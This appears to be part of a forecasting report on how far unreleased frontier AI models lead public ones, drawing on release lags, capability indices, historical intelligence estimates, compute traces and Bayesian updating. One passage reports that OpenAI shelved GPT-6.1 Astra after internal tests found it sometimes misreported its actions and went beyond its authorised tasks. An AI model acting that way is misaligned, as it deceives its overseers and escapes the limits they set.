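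Buck treats Q*, an OpenAI project, as an early form of o1. Nobody outside the company knows how capable Q* was in November 2023. Ten months overstates how long OpenAI had o1's abilities to itself if Q* was still a rough prototype then, and understates it if OpenAI had a good version well before the press heard of it.

For Mythos Preview, Buck gives a lag of one month, but Anthropic's dates are 42 days apart. Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners, so the later date is the publication of test results. Anthropic's staff also didn't have the finished model for all 42 days. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger April version that the partners received.

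The figure for Astra is a minimum. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra" to work on ten long-standing mathematical problems, so the company must have had the model for some time before that date.

Ideally, a forecaster would measure the time from when some developer first has a capability to when any public model has it. None of the four lags is exactly this interval, and a rival's release can make the capability public before the original model comes out.

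### The models that are missing

Outsiders can calculate a release lag only after the model comes out and someone discloses when it existed. Recent data therefore leave out the longest lags. Suppose developers finish one model a month for a year and release them alternately after 2 months and after 12 months. At the end of the year, an outsider has seen five releases, all with a lag of 2 months, although the average lag for the twelve models is 7 months. One remedy is to keep the unreleased models in the data and record each lag as "at least" the time that has passed so far.

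OpenAI has shown results from several such models. In July 2025 its researchers announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had no plans to release it in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The Decoder's later article *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* described an improved version as still in development.

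In September 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Mathematicians can check the proofs without the model but can't repeat the process that produced them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who would treat claims that a single agent solved problems from one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model.

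Models that developers never release are missing from the sample. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* adds that OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base. Most of GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities may therefore still reach the public in a later model, and the date they do so matters more to a capability forecaster than what happens to this particular model.

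The number of internal models a company has is a poor guide to how far ahead they are of its public ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Some may have been better than any public model, but others may have been old versions or failed experiments.

But Buck chose GPT-4 and o1 because they were big examples of hidden progress, so they overstate the typical gap between unreleased and public models. Few people write about ordinary models that are released a few weeks after their developers finish testing them.

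### Redwood's estimate of 2.5 months

Buck mainly asked how much an outsider would learn from working at a frontier developer. He guessed that having all the private information that comes with a job there would be as useful to him as learning now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later.

He thinks most of the job's value would come from learning how companies make their models safe, including how they train a model's character, which problems come up and how managers react to them. Outsiders know very little about this. He thinks learning about capabilities early matters less, because companies now release most models soon after testing them, and an employee sees only one company's models.

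He ranks secret algorithms last. Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power, so he doubts that closed developers have many important secrets. He lists some exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and that knowledge would have helped outsiders predict progress.

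The 2.5 months therefore measures the value of many kinds of information to one person, Buck, rather than a release lag. He thinks that capabilities account for only part of that value. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to researchers at the companies all the time and hears the rumours. Someone who relies on newspapers would gain more from the same job.

The figure is a guess, similar to the median view of the company staff he informally asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He also points out that insiders can misjudge things they know about, as when ChatGPT's success surprised people who had worked on it.

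Insiders may also have only just learned of a capability themselves. After the Olympiad result, an OpenAI researcher wrote in a post quoted by Willison that people at frontier companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues.

### From months to capability

Epoch AI finds that the best public score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At those rates, a lag of L months is worth

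14 × L / 12 ECI points

and multiplies the time horizon by

2^(L / 4)

| Lag | ECI points | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 months | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 8 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 12 | 5.7 |

At the current pace of progress, if the best public model can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, a model 2.5 months ahead could do the same with tasks of about 60 hours, and a model ten months ahead with tasks of about 225 hours. These figures don't measure how far ahead GPT-4 and o1 were while only OpenAI had them.

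The formulas assume smooth progress, but the highest score among public models rises in jumps. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points. The formula gives less than 5 points for a four-month lag.

A model can also be much further ahead in one field than in others. On an index that Epoch AI built from cybersecurity tests alone, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. In early April, an outsider who knew that Anthropic had been using a new model for six weeks, and allowed for six weeks of average progress, would have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

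### A base rate for the five-point lead

H is the hypothesis that some developer has an unreleased model at least 5 ECI points above the best public one. The newspaper example used an illustrative prior of 20% for H, but we can estimate a better one from the history of the index.

Suppose every model came out exactly L months after its developer finished it. The best unreleased model today would be the best public model L months from now, so H would be true today if the public record rises by at least 5 points in the next L months. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models since September 2024 shows how often the record rose that much in L months.

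| If the lag is | The record rose by 5 points or more in that time |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | About 15% of the time |
| 4 months | About 50% of the time |
| 10 months | Always |

A reasonable range for the prior is therefore 15% to 50%. A forecaster who needs a single number could give a 60% chance to a lag of 2.5 months, 30% to four months and 10% to ten months (illustrative weights):

0.6 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 34%

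The original 20% is within the range but on the low side. If she then reads the newspaper report about an impressive internal model, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 34% rises to 67%. The ends of the range, 15% and 50%, rise to 41% and 80%.

These base rates are rough. Two years contain fewer than ten separate periods of 2.5 months, so one more large jump would change the 15% noticeably. The method also assumes that an unreleased model is already as good as it will be at release, which overstates the probability of H. The early version of Mythos Preview shows how large that error can be. But the method also leaves out models that developers never release, which understates the probability.

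A forecaster can improve on the average by considering when the developer last made a big release. Just after releasing its best model, a developer often has no unreleased model that is much better. This rule isn't reliable, though, because OpenAI had tested and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within four weeks of releasing Astra.

By October 2026 she also had OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts to consider. Their hundreds of new results suggested, but did not establish, that the model that produced them was more than 5 points ahead. OpenAI had already said that the public Astra had solved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported, and the ECI covers much more than mathematics. If such a release was twice as likely with H true as with H false (an illustrative ratio), it would raise her probability from 34% to about 51%.

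### Competition, security and AI-assisted research

Buck expects competition to shorten release lags in the near term. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months, but he doubts it could do the same with a leading model now, because its lead over its rivals is much smaller. When a rival might release an equally good model next month, a developer risks losing customers by waiting.

Security concerns widen the gap. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by four American developers and found that delays between US and European releases had become less common. It found no such delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. But developers gave several specialised or powerful models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available model Fable, along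 with the restricted version of Mythos. Withdrawing the best public model can widen the gap even when unreleased models have not improved.

AI-assisted research gives developers another reason to delay releasing models. Delaney and Acharya argue that a company with a model that speeds up its own research would be reluctant to sell the same help to competitors. Buck similarly argues that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release anything. He warns that outsiders might lose access to new models and stop hearing rumours about them at the same time.

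The capability gap could grow even if release lags stayed the same. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress to 28 ECI points a year, a lag of 2.5 months would mean a gap of about 6 points instead of 3, and H would be true on most days.

Competition probably still matters more for general-purpose models, since developers make their money by selling them. For hacking and biology, where a release can do serious harm, the restrictions of 2026 are better evidence of what developers will do next. A forecaster should therefore allow for a longer lag when estimating the best hacking ability in existence than when estimating the best writing or office work.

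### Passing on inside knowledge without the secrets

Outsiders could estimate the gap better if developers disclosed more about their unreleased models, but full disclosure would help competitors and perhaps attackers. Several proposals would give outsiders the conclusions without the technical details.

California's SB 53 already requires developers to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally, according to Buck. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues list SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws relevant to internal use. They note that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

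Three months is more than twice the 42 days that Mythos Preview was in internal use before Anthropic published its results. If reports are due every 91 days, the chance that one falls due in a given 42-day period is 42/91, or 46%. More often than not, the public would have learned about such a model before the state received its next scheduled report. A report to a state office also helps outside forecasters only if the office publishes something.

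Developers may also be able to argue that a model falls outside the rules. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined AI laws passed or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only models released to others. Others exempt research and development without clearly separating it from everyday internal use. A model that helps develop a company's next model could count as either.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company, see its models before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing firm Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training instead of just before release. This would also give forecasters outside test results from closer to the day a model first exists.

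METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic gave outsiders a useful estimate of the company's rate of progress. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate that rate, but outsiders couldn't see most of its reasoning about the causes.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes replacing the human visitors with AI models. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of specific events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, such as a biological disaster if the developer released a certain model. The forecasters would run in secure environments with no outgoing network connection, and only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators would leave.

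If these forecasts proved well calibrated, an outsider could simply adopt them. If she had put the probability of H at 34% and the insiders' forecast was 60%, she should move to about 60%. She shouldn't multiply the 60% into her odds as if it were separate evidence, because the insiders' forecast would already take account of the public evidence. A newspaper leak the next day should hardly change her estimate.

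Abaluck accepts that the forecasters would first have to show that they are accurate. He suggests testing them on questions that resolve quickly, such as when a developer will release its next flagship model and how an unreleased model will score on a future benchmark. If they can't beat public forecasts on those questions despite their access, there is little reason to trust them about rare disasters. He estimates that the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. The comparison is indirect because the human forecasts date from July 2024, and he linked them to newer AI forecasts through models tested in both periods.

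Abaluck also wants a high probability of disaster to trigger a pause in development. This would give developers a strong reason to hide bad news from the forecasters, which he proposes to prevent with audits and penalties. Publishing the probabilities without an automatic pause would weaken that incentive, so it might be a better way to start. Even then, if the forecast for a developer's next model jumped overnight, its rivals would know that something had worked, though not what it was.

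## Estimating hidden capability from chips, power and other physical traces

A developer that publishes nothing about its next model still has to buy chips, find a building and draw electricity, and outsiders can see some of this. To infer capability from these traces, a forecaster first estimates the inputs, such as how many chips a data centre holds, and then estimates what the developer could make with them. Either estimate can be wrong even if the other is right. Intelligence agencies had the same difficulty with tanks, atomic bombs and missiles, and historians can now compare many of their estimates with the true figures.

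### Serial numbers on German tanks

In early 1943, economic analysts at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947) recount in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that an analyst could find secret reports to support any rate of output for any German factory, so he ended up choosing whatever seemed reasonable. The markings were better evidence because the Germans had made them for their own use, to trace faults and order spare parts.

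In the simplest case, a factory numbers its tanks from 1 up to an unknown total N, and you capture k of them at random. If m is the highest number among them, the best estimate of N is

m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive this formula from the average value of the highest number, which is k(N + 1)/(k + 1). *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) gives a quicker argument. The captured tanks leave m − k unseen numbers below m, divided among k gaps, so the average gap is (m − k)/k. Adding one average gap to m gives the same formula.

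Suppose you capture five tanks numbered 23, 57, 88, 131 and 150 (invented numbers). The estimated total is 150 × 1.2 − 1 = 179. The total must be at least 150, and if it were more than about 273, the chance that all five numbers would be 150 or lower would be under 5%. If you had captured only number 150, the estimate would be 299, and the same test would rule out only totals above 3,000.

Ruggles and Brodie compared monthly estimates from serial numbers with the figures that British and American intelligence had agreed on in August 1942, and with German records found after the war.

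| Month | Actual output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison slightly favors the serial-number estimates, because the analysts made them later and had more captured material. But when their first tank report came out, the Allies still believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in all, while the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

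The formula doesn't allow for gaps in the chassis numbers, but factories created them by skipping to the next round hundred when they changed models. Among the Mark II tanks in the analysts' sample, 42% of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block of 100 and only 10% in the last quarter. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped, and checked the result against engine numbers.

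Shortly before D-Day, Allied analysts had only two Panther tanks to examine, so they used the mould numbers on the wheels' rubber tyres. The highest number among about 20 tyres from one maker was 77, for which the formula gives an estimate of about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for spares, they estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944, close to the 276 shown in the records.

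The same method failed badly for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts counted its components correctly and estimated from them that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The real figure was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories had run short of sheet metal for the bodies, leaving components unused. The analysts saw that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than their estimate implied, but they couldn't explain the difference during the war.

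Other errors came from equipment that never reached the analysts. Their first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670, but it had made 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were experimental ones, numbered in a separate series, that Germany fired in tests and never at England or Belgium.

### Uranium and the first Soviet bomb

The CIA overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In October 1946, its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and they moved towards the later date as they studied the question further (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, just before President Truman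 announced the test, CIA analysts were still repeating the 1953 date, according to the National Security Archive.

Tight Soviet security left the analysts with little direct evidence, so they tried to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union had. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed no rich deposits, and assumed that Western export controls were keeping out the necessary equipment. In fact, Soviet miners were already working poor but adequate deposits in the Urals.

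In January 1947 a source in East Germany gave the CIA a chance to correct the mistake. He reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Factories could use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. Later that year he supplied shipping papers that showed some of it going to a known uranium plant. The quantity implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The CIA rejected this possibility in a June 1947 report because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore".

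Suppose the calcium shipments were 20 times as likely if the Soviet Union had plenty of uranium as if it had little (an illustrative ratio). An analyst who began 90% sure that uranium was scarce should have dropped to 31%. To be 90% sure afterward, he would have had to start more than 99% sure, and a few old surveys of a vast country couldn't justify that much confidence.

The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium in 1948, but it used the new figure only to predict more bombs and didn't change its predicted date for the first one. Analysts had based that date mainly on the timetable of the American wartime project. But Steury points out that Soviet scientists had help from espionage, published American information and German specialists, and knew that a bomb could work. Analysts could also track the wrong input. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that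 the agency knew the Soviet Union was producing heavy water on a large scale. Heavy water is one of two materials suitable for a reactor that makes plutonium, and the agency didn't know that the Soviet Union had chosen the other, graphite.

### The search for Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. American analysts now knew it could build such missiles, but not how many it was building. They judged that the programme had "an extremely high priority", according to a CIA history (1975). Their high estimates led to public alarm about a "missile gap".

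*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' 1960 forecasts of how many Soviet missiles would be on launchers in mid-1961: the Army and Navy predicted 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. In September 1961 a new national estimate, which the U.S. State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

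Satellites made much of the difference, although the CIA history also credits human sources and intercepted communications. Before 1961, analysts had seen few launch sites, but this was weak evidence that few existed because they had not been able to look at most of the country. Satellite photographs greatly raised the chance of seeing a launcher if it was there, so finding few became stronger evidence that there were few.

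Even a partial search can reveal a large deployment, because it is unlikely to miss every site. The sites that analysts had identified by late 1963 had about a dozen launchers each, so 150 launchers would have needed about 12 sites. If satellites had photographed only half of the places where such sites could be, and the sites were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 12 would have been about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 2 for a single site.

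Later counts confirmed that the forecasts were too high. The same agencies had predicted 200, 400 and 700 missiles for mid-1963, but a later document published by the U.S. State Department estimates that 105 to 120 launchers were operational that October.

The photographs worked so well partly because analysts who had counted the launchers had little left to infer about how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire. But a building full of chips looks much the same from above whether the model running inside is highly capable or mediocre.

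### From a data centre's power to a training run

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and companies' own statements. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so Epoch's analysts can infer a site's power supply from how much heat the cooling equipment visible in a photograph can remove. Permits and earlier photographs help them date each stage of construction.

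The next task is to convert power into chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of a data centre with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 83,000 of them. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed and lasts 90 days (illustrative figures), the site could provide

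83,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is about four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels "speculative".

The forecaster could be wrong about every number in this chain. Suppose the typical error is a factor of 1.3 for the power, 1.6 for the type of chip, 1.5 for the speed, and 3 for the share of the site's capacity that goes into one model. The last is the largest because the site might also serve customers or run experiments for part of the time. If these errors are independent, their squared logarithms add up, and the typical error in the total is a factor of about 3.6. Measuring the power perfectly would only reduce this to 3.5, so sharper satellite images would help much less than learning what the developer uses the site for.

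The factor of 1.6 for the type of chip is realistic. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, someone who mistakes a site's chips for ones two years older will underestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

Chip sales provide a separate estimate. If a manufacturer reports $30 billion in revenue from AI chips and the average price is $30,000 (illustrative figures), it has sold about a million. The total is hard to hide because the manufacturer has to report its revenue to investors, but it doesn't show who is using the chips or whether they are running. Some may be in warehouses waiting for a power connection. Comparing sales with the capacity of known data centres can reveal such a backlog.

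### What a training run can produce

Even if a forecaster knew a model's training compute exactly, she could infer less about the model than she might expect. The table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates and capabilities index scores for six models.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ calculations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
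| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same score, though xAI appears to have used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is as speculative as the one for GPT-5, and the scores have margins of error of several points, but no plausible error would eliminate a 120-fold difference in compute.

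Developers learn to train models more efficiently, which explains part of the pattern. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, it fell about 20-fold between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek used a fifth as much computing as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so by this estimate its training run was equivalent to about four GPT-4 runs.

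How a developer divides its computing between stages of training matters too. OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released five months earlier, yet GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had used a lot of computing to pretrain GPT-4.5, but for GPT-5 it relied more on the later stage that teaches a model to reason. A forecaster who knew only the exact size of both runs would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

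If efficiency triples each year, a 3.6-fold error in a compute estimate equals about 14 months of progress, which is longer than the longest known release lag in the previous section, ten months. Physical traces are therefore too imprecise to show whether a leading developer has a model a few months ahead of its public one. They are more useful for ruling out whole classes of competitor, since a group with a few hundred chips is very unlikely to be training a frontier model from scratch. Costa found no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026, so physical traces are often the only evidence available.

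### DeepSeek's chips

People can disagree about a developer's inputs while talking about different quantities, as happened with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 modified to comply with American export rules. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. The company said this excluded its earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure as the cost of building a frontier model.

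Outsiders can partly check the claim. DeepSeek published the model's weights, which show that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The company said that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Spread over 2.79 million chip-hours, the training computation implies that each H800 ran at about a third of its top speed at ordinary precision, which is believable for a well-run project. This check can't catch every false claim, because DeepSeek also supplied the token count.

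The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation in total. A House of Representatives committee on China concluded that year that DeepSeek had built its technology at least partly on restricted American chips, according to The Cipher Brief. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company had "large volumes" of H100s, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

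DeepSeek's account of training V3 on 2,048 chips would be about equally likely whether or not it had a large secret stock, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use only a small share of them to train one model. The account therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether such a stock exists. It is much better evidence of what it would cost someone else to train a similar model once the research is done. The size of the whole stock matters more for predicting DeepSeek's next model, because developers use most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

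None of the claims about DeepSeek's chip stock came with an inventory that outsiders could check, and the committee and the official were both arguing for stricter export controls. In late 2026 the firmest public evidence is still DeepSeek's models. They show that the company can build systems within several months of the American frontier through some combination of chips and skill, but not how many chips it has or how it got them.

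A forecaster should avoid filling this gap by assuming that the export controls work. She would then count only the chips that China could legally buy, much as the CIA counted the uranium it thought the Soviet Union could reach, and would miss smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad. If a Chinese company releases a model that seems to need more computing power than she thought the company had, she should consider raising her estimates of both its computing power and its efficiency.

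### Why released Chinese models are a lower bound

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so people often use the open-weight lag to judge how far behind China is. As described in the previous section, the open-weight lag averaged four months in 2026. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the ECI. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that scores 153.5, five months earlier.

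Published figures for the lag vary. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, and attributes an estimate of about seven months to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own figure is four months, for open-weight models since January 2026. The seven-month estimate may cover a longer period or a different set of models, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the difference between the two as evidence that China is catching up.

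All these figures compare models that people can use. The best released Chinese model sets a lower bound on Chinese capability, because China may have a better one that it hasn't released. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". It could be larger because American developers have unreleased models too. The lower bound doesn't show which country is hiding more.

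The highest serial number seen is a lower bound on the number of tanks, and the tank formula corrects it by adding the average gap between the numbers seen. This works because every tank has the same chance of capture. AI developers choose which models to release, and a military project might release none, so no similar formula can estimate how far hidden models exceed the released ones. The count missed the experimental V-2 rockets for the same reason.

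A forecaster can still roughly estimate how far ordinary companies' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. If Chinese developers hold their models for 2.5 months before release (an illustrative lag), the previous section's conversion puts their best unreleased models about 3 ECI points ahead. Companies that depend on open releases for their reputation have little reason to wait much longer. For a state project, the forecaster has to rely on evidence about chips, staff and buildings.

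The bound also fails if overfitting has inflated the released model's score. Outsiders can check for this by running new tests on the open weights.

### Finding a secret project

Scher and Thiergart reviewed ways governments could check that others were keeping to an AI agreement. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, mainly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A project with 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be visible. If it were divided among 20 sites, each would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use.

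Dividing a project makes each site harder to find but gives searchers more sites to look for. Suppose, for illustration, that a search has an 80% chance of finding the single large site. If it has an independent 8% chance of finding each of the 20 small sites, it still has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Splitting the project therefore helps to hide it only if the chance of finding each site falls below about 8%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a method of concealment that works at one site will probably work at the others.

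Searchers also have to tell secret AI sites from ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Suppose a survey flags 10% of secret AI sites and 5% of ordinary data centres as suspicious. With 20 secret sites among 500 ordinary ones, it would flag 2 secret sites and 25 ordinary ones, so a flagged site would have only a 7% chance of being secret. Inspectors would need another source of evidence before acting.

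Tracking chips avoids much of this because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but the count has to be very accurate. If the factories had produced 5 million AI chips (an illustrative total) and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the missing 150,000 would be more than enough for the project with 100,000. Most of the missing chips might be broken, resold or badly recorded, so the shortfall would show that a secret project was possible but would be weak evidence that one existed.

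Whistleblowers and interviews could fill some of the gap, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. An employee can describe what a model does, so the forecaster doesn't need to make either estimate but does have to judge the employee's reliability.

Searching also gets harder each year. If each year the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold and chips do 1.6 times as much per watt, the power needed falls almost fivefold. A project that needed 120 megawatts would need about 25 a year later and 5 the year after that. A failed search for large sites is therefore good evidence against a secret project at the frontier, where developers use as much computing as they can get, but much weaker evidence against one two years behind.

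## Whether forecasters update by the right amount

Forecasters who know how to weigh a benchmark score or a leak may still change their forecasts too much or too little when one arrives. This is hard to judge from outside because nobody can look up the correct probability that an AI capability will exist by a given date. But if a forecaster follows Bayes' theorem, her successive probabilities must fit together in certain ways, and anyone with a record of them can check whether they do.

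### Why the average change should be zero

In the newspaper example, the forecaster's 20% would rise to 50% if the report appeared and fall to about 14% if it didn't. By her own figures, the chance of a report was 16%. The average of her two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is

0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 14.3% = 20%

She is back where she started, and the same is true for any evidence E and any hypothesis H:

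P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The left side is her current forecast, and the right side is the average of her possible later forecasts. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one. If she expects her forecast to average 30% next month, she should already be forecasting 30%.

She can still predict which way her forecast will probably move. In this example, it has an 84% chance of falling by six points and a 16% chance of rising by 30.

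*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a complaint that forecasters whose probability for something creeps upwards for years should notice the trend and go all the way at once. This can be bad advice, because a forecast can climb steadily even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, and each week it either rises by one point or falls to zero. For the average change to be zero, the first rise must have a probability of 50/51, the second 51/52, and so on up to 99/100. The product of these probabilities is 50%, so half the time the forecast climbs to 100% one point at a time and never falls. Anyone who saw only that climb would think the forecaster was updating too slowly.

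### Carlsmith and the waterfall

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to AI risk in a 2023 essay, after noticing that each impressive new model made many people much more worried about an AI catastrophe. If they had expected models to improve, they should have been worried already.

He asks the reader to suppose she sees an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She is inconsistent if she says 10% today but would jump to 50% on seeing a model she already thinks is likely.

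Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of less than 8% if the systems arrived. He realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warrants if he were facing such systems, so 5% was too low.

The martingale property also limits how much a forecaster can expect to change her mind. If there is a chance c that her probability p will one day be x times as large, those cases alone contribute c × x × p to the average of her possible future probabilities. That average has to equal p, so c can't be more than 1/x. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% should think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever put it at 10%.

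Even so, some sensible people should expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign one mile down that says so. You will probably pass that point without seeing the sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, but her worry should rise only a little. If she goes from 8% to 50% when no sign appears, either she has learned something else or her 8% was wrong.

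The argument assumes that a forecaster's later self will respond sensibly to evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that she'll think a crash is more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more about AI, because that self will have seen more of it, but he says this is a judgment call.

### Movement and uncertainty

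Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster follows Bayes' theorem, her total movement should, on average, equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

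The proof is short. Call her next forecast q. Its average is p, so

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

Her uncertainty is expected to fall by

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

When a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the forecast's expected total movement equals its uncertainty at the start. That total is 0.25 for a forecast that begins at 50% and 0.16 for one that begins at 20%.

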